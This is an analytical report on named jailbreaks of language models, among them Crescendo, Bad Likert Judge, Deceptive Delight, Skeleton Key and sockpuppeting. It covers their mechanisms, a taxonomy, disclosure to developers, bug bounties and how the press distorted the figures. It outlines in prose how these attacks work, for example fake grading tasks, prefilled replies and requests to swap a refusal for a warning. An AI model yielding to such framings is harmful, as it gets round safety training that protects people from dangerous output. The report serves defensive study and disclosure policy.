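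Unit 42 acknowledges that researchers often use models as judges. Russinovich and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to judge the results of Crescendo. They added a second round of judging, partly because GPT-4 sometimes recognized in its output that an attack had worked but refused to mark it as a success, saying this would violate its safety rules. Grading harmful text could therefore make a model more cautious in their experiment, whereas Unit 42's technique uses grading to make a model less cautious.

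Bad Likert Judge is original in using a grading task as the disguise. None of the techniques that Giarrusso and colleagues define is built on grading, although they wrote after Unit 42 published. This makes Bad Likert Judge the best candidate for a new form among the named jailbreaks. It could also be the first to exploit a new weakness, if models are vulnerable because they can grade harmful text, but Unit 42 did not test that separately.

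Bad Likert Judge resembles many-shot jailbreaking less closely. Unit 42 describes many-shot as an attack that exploits a model's capacity to read long texts, and the attacker has to supply many harmful exchanges for the model to imitate. Bad Likert Judge takes two to four messages and leaves the model to write the harmful text, so it is probably less work for the attacker, though Unit 42 did not compare the two.

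Bad Likert Judge shows little sign of being more reliable than earlier attacks, since it did only about as well as Crescendo on the 17 public chatbots Unit 42 tested.

### Skeleton Key, Policy Puppetry and sockpuppeting

Skeleton Key exploits a known weakness, which is that a model may accept changes to its own rules. Attackers had been telling models to ignore their instructions since at least 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*. The DAN prompts are a later example. Skeleton Key's new element is a smaller request, that the model add a warning to a harmful answer instead of withholding it.

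It may also have been more effective than DAN on the commercial models of 2024, but nobody has published a comparison on the same models. DAN had a low success rate on Unit 42's 17 chatbots, but it worked in 7 of 22 conversations when Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva, a small Italian model. The sample is tiny, but an old jailbreak may well keep working if the developer has not trained the model against it.

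Policy Puppetry also resembles earlier attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues describe a family of attacks based on false claims of special authority, some of which use formatting to look more official, and link the family to a May 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. Imitating a policy file may have been a new way to claim that authority. HiddenLayer's more important claim was that one approach worked on models from many developers.

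Sockpuppeting has the weakest claim to be new. *Sockpuppeting*, Do's report for Trend Micro, credits Dotsinski and Eustratiadis with both the technique and its name. But Li and colleagues treated it as a known attack in August 2024, when they barred their testers from supplying the beginning of a model's reply. Giarrusso and colleagues trace a close relative, in which the attacker tells the model how to begin, to Wei and colleagues in 2023. They attribute it to a model's tendency to keep a conversation coherent, much like the self-consistency Do describes.

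Do emphasises that sockpuppeting needs no special tools, no access to the model's internals and no automated search for the right wording. That makes it easy to use, but supplying the first words of a reply was just as easy in 2024. Trend Micro's contribution was to test which commercial services still allowed it.

### Do the named attacks share a mechanism?

Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families, and the table shows where the named techniques seem to belong. The placements of many-shot jailbreaking and gradual escalation are theirs, and the others follow from their definitions. "Data poisoning" here means manipulating the conversation, not the training data.

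| Technique | Closest family | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Data poisoning | Requests that gradually become more harmful |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Data poisoning | Many examples of compliance |
| Deceptive Delight | Cognitive overload | Harmless topics as a distraction |
| Bad Likert Judge | Cognitive overload or goal conflict | An indirect task |
| Skeleton Key | Privilege escalation or goal conflict | A change to the model's rules |
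| Policy Puppetry | Privilege escalation | False authority |
| Sockpuppeting | Goal conflict | A reply that has already begun |

The boundaries between the families are not firm. Deceptive Delight could also count as goal conflict, which includes attacks that combine legitimate and harmful objectives. Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of their students' conversations more than one label. They also asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in successful attacks. Given the taxonomy, it found on average only 26% of the families that people had assigned, compared with 22% without it. GPT-5 may be bad at this task, but the result is a reason not to treat the families as seven separate weaknesses.

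Such a taxonomy also classifies attacks by what the attacker does, and two attacks that look different could have the same effect inside a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo's effect inside two versions of a small Llama 3 model, one of which had "circuit breakers", a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

The researchers first trained classifiers on the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless single-message exchanges with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then applied them to the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo attacks, varying how much of the earlier conversation they gave the model. When they included more of it, the classifiers generally marked less of the same reply as harmful.

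This finding fits poorly with the formula from Sun and colleagues, in which the whole conversation stays about as harmful as the plain request. These models treated the harmful reply as less harmful in the context of the whole conversation. Checking the whole conversation may therefore help a separate filter more than it helps the model itself.

The result was nearly the same when Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message. For these models, it seems to matter little whether the text arrives in several messages or whether the model wrote the earlier replies itself, although the content of those replies did matter in some cases. "Multi-turn" may therefore describe how attackers usually build up the context rather than why the attack works, and a single-message attack such as many-shot could work in a similar way.

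It is plausible but unproven that Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge also work by making harmful text look harmless to the model. If so, the same classifiers should mark most harmful replies to these attacks as harmless. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only Crescendo, and they warn that the classifiers may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

### When a new form matters

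A security firm can tell defenders something useful by publishing a new form of attack on a known weakness, because some defences work only against the kinds of attack their developers had in mind.

In earlier research, unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded against circuit breakers an average of 3.8% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, but that figure may be too high. They report 20 attempts at each of ten tasks, so each task's success rate should be a multiple of 5%, yet most of the published rates are not. The rates match 83 successes in 153 attempts, which leaves 47 of the 200 attempts unaccounted for. Even if all 47 failed, the success rate would be 41.5%, about eleven times the rate for single-message attacks.

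Training against known jailbreaks can have the same limitation. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers train a model to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever the request. This may be one reason three of the models they tested gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. A model trained this way could resist familiar attacks very well and still be vulnerable to an unfamiliar one.

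The best recent evidence comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers expect published prompts to work poorly when copied exactly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. They argue that the underlying mechanism still works when an attacker uses it in a new form. They divided known attacks into 67 parts, which can form more than 100 million combinations, and tested samples of those combinations on four models in July 2026. A combination counted as a "universal" jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

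Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations assembled by experts, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Rearranging existing techniques was therefore enough to defeat two of the four models. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, as Crescendo does. Because so many combinations are possible, finding a new form of attack is, by itself, fairly ordinary.

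Describing an old weakness clearly can still help defenders. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the attacker's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether each was an attempt to break the model's rules. GPT-5 recognised 60 without the taxonomy and 71 with it. The test included no innocent conversations, so it does not show how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag them.

For Unit 42's techniques, the argument holds up better against safety training than against content filters, which at their strongest setting stopped most of the Bad Likert Judge attacks. It is also unclear whether Deceptive Delight or Bad Likert Judge can get past any defence that stops Crescendo. Unit 42 tried all three techniques on a DeepSeek model, but all three worked, so the result does not settle the question.

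## What model developers were told and what they changed

A model developer that learns of a jailbreak can acknowledge the report without changing anything. It can also block one prompt, which stops people who copy the published wording but perhaps not people who reword it. It can update a content filter to catch a wider range of attempts, but this protects only the products behind that filter. It can change its safety training, which can protect every copy of the new model but not copies of the old one. Developers' public statements seldom make clear which of these they have done.

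### Skeleton Key

Microsoft says it shared its findings on Skeleton Key with the affected developers before publication and helped them decide how to address the problem. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have said publicly what they did with the information, though they may have changed their products without announcing it.

Microsoft also had to fix its own products. It used Prompt Shields, a filter in its Azure cloud service, to detect and block the attack. It also reports "software updates" to the technology behind its other AI products, including the Copilot assistants, but doesn't specify whether these were new filters, new system instructions or further training.

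Prompt Shields was on by default for models that Azure's catalogue offered as a service, but customers could adjust how strict it was. Microsoft recommended the strictest setting. It also added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its tool for testing AI systems, so that customers could try the attack on their own products. Microsoft published no success rates for the attack from before or after the changes, so readers cannot tell how much the changes helped.

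### Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge

Unit 42 says that Palo Alto Networks shared its findings on Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use such information to protect their customers and disrupt attackers. The findings could help these companies detect the techniques in a customer's traffic, but sharing them with the group would not change the models.

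Neither post mentions whether Unit 42 notified the developers of the models it tested, though it may well have done so privately. The PYMNTS headline *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* suggests a direct warning, but the article draws on the public post about Bad Likert Judge.

No developer appears to have responded publicly to Bad Likert Judge. The closest thing to a check on their products is Techopedia's test of the technique on Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT 4o-mini and DeepSeek within a week of publication. All three gave at least partial answers, so their developers had not fully blocked the published prompts by then. A week is a short time to retrain a model but might be enough to update a filter.

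### Two cases with a dated record

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports of security flaws to the companies concerned and publishes notes on them. In 2025 it published notes on three jailbreaks found by individual researchers rather than security firms. Unlike the Unit 42 posts, these notes list the companies and the dates on which CERT/CC notified them.

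Dave Kuszmar reported Time Bandit, a jailbreak that confuses ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. heise online's *ChatGPT*, citing BleepingComputer, reports that Kuszmar contacted OpenAI soon after finding it, and that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, an outside platform for reporting flaws. According to its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later.

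A blocked prompt may not mean that a jailbreak has been fixed. In CERT/CC's own test, ChatGPT removed the tester's message for breaking OpenAI's rules and then answered it anyway, several times in a row.

The note states that OpenAI has "mitigated" the flaw, but the only support is a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson. The statement acknowledges the researchers' work and describes the company's general work on safety, but does not identify a change. CERT/CC does not report a retest. DevX reported that the jailbreak still worked in some cases after OpenAI had acknowledged it, but did not give a success rate.

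The other note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers a jailbreak called Inception, which nests one fictional scenario inside another, and a second jailbreak, which is unnamed. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so these developers had between 17 and 50 days' notice. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no notification date for Microsoft.

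Only DeepSeek's reply is on record. The company argued that the model had hallucinated the "system prompt" in the researcher's example rather than leaked a real one. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the same note lists DeepSeek among the services on which Inception works.

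CERT/CC also writes that various developers provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But it records receiving no statement from any of the six developers other than DeepSeek, though some may have replied by another route. The note comes from a neutral coordinator and gives exact dates, but it does not establish which companies changed their services or what they changed.

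### Why software disclosure is a poor fit

A researcher who discovers an ordinary software flaw reports it privately to the company, which finds and corrects the faulty code and releases a new version. The researcher then publishes the details. Customers can check their version number to see whether they have the correction, and those who install it have little to fear from publication.

Developers usually can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line of code, because safety training only makes a model tend to refuse. They can make an attack succeed less often without preventing it entirely. Cutting an attack's success rate from 65% to 10% would be a large improvement, but an attacker who kept trying would still probably succeed. It is unclear whether CERT/CC should list such a model as affected.

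Checking that a fix works also takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts, all of which fail. Even then, the result applies only to the wordings and topics tested.

A single correction does not reach every user. The same model may run on several cloud services with different filters, and a developer cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend considering whether anyone can patch a weakness before deciding how much to publish about it. Waiting 45 or 90 days does not make the details safe to publish if nobody can patch the weakness.

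### A fix that can be checked

Sockpuppeting is an exception because it depends on a specific feature that lets the caller write the opening of the model's reply. A service can stop the attack by returning an error for any request that ends with such an opening.

Anyone with access to the service can check this fix with a single harmless request. In his report for Trend Micro, Do found that Amazon's Bedrock service rejected these requests for both models he tried there. Anthropic removed the feature from all its Claude 4.6 models, and OpenAI's own service blocks it too. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company would not offer the feature because it gets around some of the safety training.

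These blocks were already in place when Do ran his tests, so they were not a response to Trend Micro's report. He does not mention notifying the companies whose models he successfully attacked.

The fix is also part of the hosting service rather than the model. Google's Vertex AI rejected the requests for Claude 4.6 Opus but accepted them for Gemini and the older Claude 4 Sonnet. Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o, which OpenAI protects on its own service. Three common programs for running open models (Ollama, vLLM and TGI) do not reject such requests by default. A customer who moves the same model to another service can therefore lose the protection. Do recommends testing for sockpuppeting even where a block exists.

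Blocking these requests has some impact on normal use, although Do says it has none. The feature had legitimate uses, and Anthropic's customers had to switch to other methods when it disappeared. Still, the disruption is modest for a fix that stops the attack completely on a given service. No similar block exists for Deceptive Delight or Bad Likert Judge, because both consist of ordinary messages from a user.

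### What bounty programmes pay for

Many technology companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, but most jailbreaks do not qualify. In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems that excludes jailbreaks in general (OpenAI, 2026). Its examples of what it will not pay for are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition is hard for a typical jailbreak to meet, for the same reasons that the disclosure process for software flaws suits jailbreaks poorly.

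The programme does cover attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. The victim in these cases is someone other than the attacker, and Google has long made a similar distinction. An earlier set of its criteria, published by Dark Reading, excluded jailbreaks that users perform in their own sessions. When Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that jailbreaks still did not qualify for payment, nor did prompt injections, but that Google wanted researchers to report them anyway.

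The main exception is the universal jailbreak. In these programmes, "universal" means that a jailbreak works across many harmful requests to one developer's models, whereas HiddenLayer used the word for an approach that works on models from many developers. Anthropic says participants in an early test of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of content filters, had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also used ten questions, on biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked on all ten without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts.

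This is a much higher standard than a good average success rate. If a technique succeeded on each question 64.6% of the time, as Deceptive Delight did with the filters off, and the results were independent, it would answer all ten in a single run only

0.646¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

of the time. (Retries would raise the figure considerably, and filters would lower it.)

Developers have good reasons to set the standard this high. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one provides much less help. Narrow jailbreaks are also easy to produce. FAR.AI counted more than 100 million possible combinations of known attack parts, and a developer that paid for every new one that worked could keep paying without making its model much safer.

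Rewards for finding jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024. By March 2026, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) listed a maximum of $35,000 for a new one that produced detailed, accurate information about biological threats. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Software flaws can still earn more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI also pays extra for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the fault.

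Both biology programmes are private and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal even jailbreaks that have been fixed, unless the company gives permission. This keeps dangerous methods out of circulation, but it also prevents the public from learning how many universal jailbreaks participants found or whether the fixes worked. A security firm that wanted to publish a named technique would have to get Anthropic's consent or report it outside the programme. Bad Likert Judge and Deceptive Delight might not have qualified for the programmes, since Unit 42 tested them on a range of ordinary harms and reported averages rather than success on every request.

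### Withholding the attack but keeping the evidence

Partial publication is an alternative to public posts and confidential bounties. For their October 2026 benchmark, Maple and colleagues published the overall results and scoring rules but withheld anything that would help someone repeat the attacks, including the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks. MLCommons, the industry and research consortium behind the benchmark, keeps the full record of prompts, replies and human ratings for authorised auditors and researchers.

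Secrecy also keeps the test valid. If the prompts were public, a developer could train a model to refuse them and raise its score without making it safer in general.

Maple and colleagues decide how much detail to publish based on the worst realistic harm it could cause, since a published result can't be withdrawn. They give each model an overall grade, but average the results for each type of harm across all eight models. They expect never to publish anything more specific about weapons capable of mass harm. They reached a different conclusion for child sexual exploitation because child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

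They will publish those results only when they can attach a margin of error that includes the judge's mistakes, which they could not do with this version of the benchmark. The condition came from a member organisation, and security firms could usefully adopt it. Unit 42 published success rates for individual models in individual categories without margins of error, and some of those rates were apparently based on about 20 cases.

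A developer cannot easily suppress a bad result. All eight models in the benchmark are open, so a developer could refuse publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of them did. MLCommons also shared the preliminary results with its working group and outside experts before publication.

The arrangement's credibility depends on who can inspect the evidence. Maple and colleagues have so far reported one review of the attack programs, by a member organisation. The benchmark's many contributors include people at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all develop models. An audit by a group with no stake in the results would be more convincing.

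### Should the models be anonymous?

Unit 42 did not name the eight models it tested because it wanted to avoid false impressions about particular companies. This is a fair concern, since it could not test every model and readers might have assumed that untested ones were safer. Naming a weak model could also direct attackers to it before its developer had time to respond, although Unit 42 does not make this argument.

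Anonymity did not keep companies' names out of the news. The Hacker News listed six companies as the developers of the models in the Bad Likert Judge test, and Data Center Knowledge named OpenAI in its headline, *AI Exploit Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs*. Readers could suspect any of the six of having developed Model 6, the least resistant, and the developer of Model 5, the most resistant, could not claim credit. In this respect, anonymity was unfair to the developers whose models resisted better.

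Withholding the names of the tested models removes most of the pressure on developers to improve them. Customers cannot avoid the weakest model or ask its developer what has changed, and the developer cannot show that a later version performs better. Outside researchers who get a lower success rate cannot tell whether a developer has fixed its model.

Naming models is more likely to mislead readers when the differences between them are small, so the objection to naming them is stronger in those cases. In the Bad Likert Judge test, Model 5's average success rate was about 40 percentage points lower than any other model's, far more than chance or a moderately inconsistent judge would produce. Unit 42 could have named the models when reporting the overall averages and left out the less reliable rates for each category.

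Unit 42 could also have sent each developer its own results, allowed a fixed period for a response and then published the names with the replies. If it thought that unfair, it could have given the names and records to an independent auditor. The case for anonymity is weaker now that developers have replaced most of their leading models from 2024. Publishing the names now would do those companies little commercial harm and would let researchers repeat the tests on any models still available.

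## Why security firms name and publicise jailbreaks

Unit 42 withheld the names of the models it tested but gave each technique a memorable name. Such names help both the people who defend AI systems and the companies that sell them protection.

### What a shared name makes possible

A name lets a security team search for a technique such as Deceptive Delight, list it in a report and ask whether a product detects it, without having to describe it every time and hope that colleagues elsewhere recognise the description. Unit 42 labelled its DeepSeek post with the names Bad Likert Judge, Crescendo and Deceptive Delight, next to older labels such as keyloggers and SQL injection. Other firms use the names to track threats. Anvilogic's *'Bad Likert Judge' Exposes Gaps in AI Content Moderation and Safety* (2025), an entry in its threat reports, came out nine days after Unit 42 published the technique.

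Names also make it easier to add attacks to testing tools. Microsoft had added Skeleton Key to its PyRIT tool by the time it published its post on the attack. Keysight released its test for Deceptive Delight on 20 June 2025, almost eight months after Unit 42's post. The test is part of BreakingPoint, a product that sends simulated attacks to a customer's systems to test their defences.

However, Keysight's test differs slightly from the attack that Unit 42 described, which Unit 42 defines as multi-turn. Keysight's researchers found that a single request could work if it included an invented earlier reply from the model, and they put this version into the product under the original name. Keysight's version therefore seems to rely partly on the same weakness as sockpuppeting. A service that rejects invented replies could pass Keysight's test and still be vulnerable to the original multi-turn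 attack.

Journalists have also confused the terms. An article in The Hacker News treats "multi-turn" and "many-shot" as synonyms and gives Crescendo and Deceptive Delight as examples of many-shot jailbreaking, which is a different attack that needs only one long message. A defender who relied on the article could test for the wrong attack.

### What the firms sell

Microsoft recommends four kinds of protection against Skeleton Key: filters on what users send, filters on what the model replies, careful system instructions and monitoring for abuse. All but the system instructions involve a Microsoft product. The company recommends its own Azure AI Content Safety for both kinds of filter and cites the monitoring in its Azure OpenAI Service as an example.

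Unit 42's clearest sales pitch is in its DeepSeek post, which twice recommends Palo Alto Networks products and Unit 42's own AI Security Assessment. Unit 42 says the assessment can "speed up innovation" and "boost productivity", benefits unrelated to the jailbreak tests. The post appeared in January 2025, when Unit 42 called DeepSeek "a notable new competitor". Unit 42 already had two named techniques to try on it, and the Deceptive Delight prompts needed only "minimal modifications". A firm with its own named attacks can quickly publish about any new model that attracts attention.

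All three Unit 42 posts also give telephone numbers for its incident response team, for readers who think they "might have been compromised". A jailbreak of somebody else's chatbot does not compromise the reader's computers, so this is probably standard text that Unit 42 adds to its research. (Keysight credits Deceptive Delight to Unit 42's "Incident Response team", possibly because of that text.)

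A named jailbreak can help sell other firms' products too. Keysight ends its article on Deceptive Delight with an advertisement for a subscription that supplies new attacks and other updates every two weeks. Customers can easily see what they are getting if each attack has a name.

Larger security companies have also been buying firms that specialise in AI. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. According to Montalbano's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs*, Robust Intelligence had helped develop a named jailbreak, Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Research like this shows customers, and perhaps potential acquirers, what a firm can do, though that doesn't mean the jailbreak led to Cisco's purchase.

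### Did the incentive affect the research?

A security firm benefits when readers worry about jailbreaks, because it sells protection against them. This is a reason to check its results, but it does not show that the firm distorted them. Academic researchers also choose catchy names, such as CodeChameleon, and a high success rate helps them get published and cited. Choices that a firm could reasonably have made differently would be better evidence of bias.

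Some of Unit 42's choices went against its commercial interest. In its summary of Bad Likert Judge, it used the lower of its two figures for the rise in the success rate. It also reported that content filters supplied with the AI services it tested, not by Palo Alto Networks, stopped most of the attacks. For Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 recommended clearer system instructions as well as filters. An operator can list the permitted topics, repeat the safety rules and give the model a narrow role, such as technical writer, without buying anything from a security firm.

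In both posts, Unit 42 also says that most models are safe when used responsibly. This is good evidence that Unit 42 is not simply being alarmist, but weaker evidence against a commercial motive. Palo Alto Networks sells to organisations that are adopting AI and advertises its products as a way to "fuel" that adoption. A customer who gave up on AI would have less to protect. The company does best if customers believe AI is safe if they manage it carefully, which is roughly what Unit 42 tells them.

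The DeepSeek post is harder to defend. It omits the reassurance, gives no success rates and recommends monitoring employees rather than filtering what the model produces. It is the only one of the three Unit 42 posts whose main advice is to use the company's own products.

Unit 42 may have had an innocent reason for not recommending content filters, since an employer cannot add one to a public chatbot's website but can monitor whether staff use it. However, Unit 42 tested a model that organisations can download and run themselves, and a filter would have been an obvious recommendation for them. Unit 42 had recommended filters only a month earlier. The omission looks convenient, though a single post written quickly about a model in the news is not enough to establish bias.

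### How the figures travelled

Journalists used the names in their coverage. Dark Reading's *AI Chatbots Ditch Guardrails After 'Deceptive Delight' Cocktail* calls the technique "a highball" and includes a photograph of a cocktail. SC Media put the 65% success rate in its headline instead. ITPro's headline, *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models*, emphasises hackers, although Unit 42 reported only its own tests and no use by criminals.

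These articles cannot show whether the name attracted the coverage, because the post also reported a striking success rate. A better test would compare them with coverage of Unit 42's study of 17 public chatbots, which introduced no new technique but was more informative about the risk to ordinary users.

The figures for Bad Likert Judge changed more as they spread. Unit 42 had published two figures for the average rise in the success rate, "more than 60%" and "over 75 percentage points", though the actual rise was about 63 points. Most outlets used the first. Lakshmanan (2025), in *New AI Jailbreak Method ‘Bad Likert Judge’ Boosts Attack Success Rates*, put "Over 60%" in the headline of the article for The Hacker News, and SC Media also reported "more than 60%".

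Because the coverage omitted the word "points", a literal reading makes the technique seem much weaker than it was. A 60% increase on the average baseline of 12.1% would give a success rate of about 19%, whereas an increase of 60 percentage points gives about 72%.

Other outlets used the second figure. Salminen and Swaroop's note for the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Cybersecurity researchers discover “Bad Likert Judge,” a new AI jailbreaking technique*, reported an average increase of 75%, again omitting the word "points". Techopedia did the same, but its key takeaways turned the increase into an "average 75% success rate", which is close to the actual average of 75.5%.

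Techopedia also wrongly reported that the increase reached 80% for "the least secure models". Model 6, the least secure, had the smallest increase.

The law firm's note and Techopedia's article are so similar that one probably drew on the other, or both on a third account. Both divide the technique into three steps, whereas Unit 42 describes two steps and optional follow-ups. Both also explain that the other model, whose answers the target is supposed to judge, does not exist and is a "trick". The 75% figure's appearance in both is therefore probably not independent confirmation.

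The most misleading version appeared in Dark Reading, which introduced Montalbano's article with the claim that the technique "increases the likelihood of a successful cyberattack by 60%". Montalbano's own text correctly refers to the attack success rate. Data Center Knowledge, a sister site, republished the opening of the article with almost the same introductory line.

Unit 42 measured how often models without filters wrote harmful text. Four of its eight categories, including hate and self-harm, have nothing to do with cyber-attacks. Malware is the most closely related category, but an attacker who obtains malicious code still has to make it work, deliver it and get past the victim's defences. A model could therefore answer many more malware requests with very little effect on the number of successful cyber-attacks.

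Anvilogic quoted Unit 42 accurately but chose an extreme example, a 95% success rate for harassment on Model 6. That model already answered 60% of harassment requests without the technique, so the technique added 35 percentage points.

The table compares six accounts of the same experiment.

| Account | Average rise | Reduction from filters | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | "more than 60%" and "over 75 percentage points" | 89.2 points | Anonymous |
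| The Hacker News | More than 60% | 89.2 points | Six companies |
| Montalbano | More than 60% | 89.2 points | Six companies |
| Anvilogic | More than 60% | 89.2 points | Three companies, as examples |
| Salminen and Swaroop | 75% | 89.2% | No companies named |
| Techopedia | 75% | 89.2% | Anonymous |

A reduction of 89.2 points is impossible, so the three accounts that quoted Unit 42 word for word repeated its mistake. Techopedia, like Salminen and Swaroop, gave the more plausible 89.2%, but probably by accident, since both also dropped "points" from the figure for the rise, where it was needed.

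### Where did the six companies come from?

Unit 42 had anonymised the models, but The Hacker News and Montalbano named the same six companies, in a different order. Neither gives a source for the list.

The list may have come from Unit 42's advice on filters. The post refers readers to other pages about widely used content filters, and a journalist could have mistaken the companies behind those filters for the model developers. Montalbano's wording fits this explanation, because she lists "Azure", Microsoft's cloud service, which supplies filters. A list of model developers would normally include "Microsoft" instead.

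This is only a guess, and Unit 42 may have given the names to journalists directly. When Dark Reading covered Deceptive Delight in October 2024, it correctly described the eight models as unnamed, so it may have had a reason to name companies this time. The Hacker News and Montalbano agree, but this is weak evidence because one may have copied the other or both may have made the same mistake. It is safer to treat the six companies as unverified until Unit 42 confirms the list.

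The headlines on Montalbano's article and its reprint singled out OpenAI, although Unit 42 attributed none of its published results to an OpenAI model.

### The comparison with named software flaws

Security firms named software flaws long before they named jailbreaks. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon, which found the flaw independently of a Google researcher, gave it its name, a logo and a website. The flaw also had an official number, CVE-2014-0160, in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws.

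Many more flaws received names and logos after that, and some of them were not especially serious. In response, CERT/CC, the coordination centre that later published notes on Time Bandit and Inception, introduced a scheme called Vulnonym in 2020, which automatically gives flaws with CVE numbers neutral names made of two ordinary words. These names are easier to remember than numbers but don't suggest how dangerous the flaws are.

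Heartbleed is weak evidence about the effect of a name. It received enormous press attention, and many large websites fixed it quickly, but it could also expose passwords and encryption keys across much of the web, so people had good reason to act whatever it was called. To measure the effect of names, researchers have to compare named flaws with unnamed ones of similar severity.

If names attract press attention to software flaws, they probably do the same for jailbreaks. Dark Reading's cocktail headline depended on the name Deceptive Delight.

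A name is probably more likely to exaggerate the danger of a jailbreak than of a software flaw. Software flaws usually have a separate severity score, calculated by a published method, which readers can check. A named jailbreak usually has only a success rate that the firm measured in its own way, and some have none. Microsoft chose "Skeleton Key" to describe a complete bypass, although GPT-4 resisted the attack in ordinary user messages. Microsoft's post also classifies the attack as "Explicit: forced instruction-following", which is more informative but much less likely to appear in a headline.

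Of the possible benefits of naming software vulnerabilities, faster patching applies least to jailbreaks. Publicity about Heartbleed could persuade thousands of administrators to install an existing fix, but customers have nothing to install in response to Bad Likert Judge. Publicity about that jailbreak can still persuade an operator to switch on a filter or a developer to do more safety training. It also reaches people who want to try the attack, and they don't have to wait for a developer to act.

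Neutral names for jailbreaks would solve only part of the problem. A CVE number refers to a particular flaw in particular software, and Vulnonym could rely on that definition. Jailbreaks have no equivalent definition, which is why Keysight could sell a one-message test under the name of a multi-turn attack. Security firms could make the names more precise without publishing any prompts if they agreed on what each name covers, including the number of messages and whether the attacker may supply the model's earlier replies.
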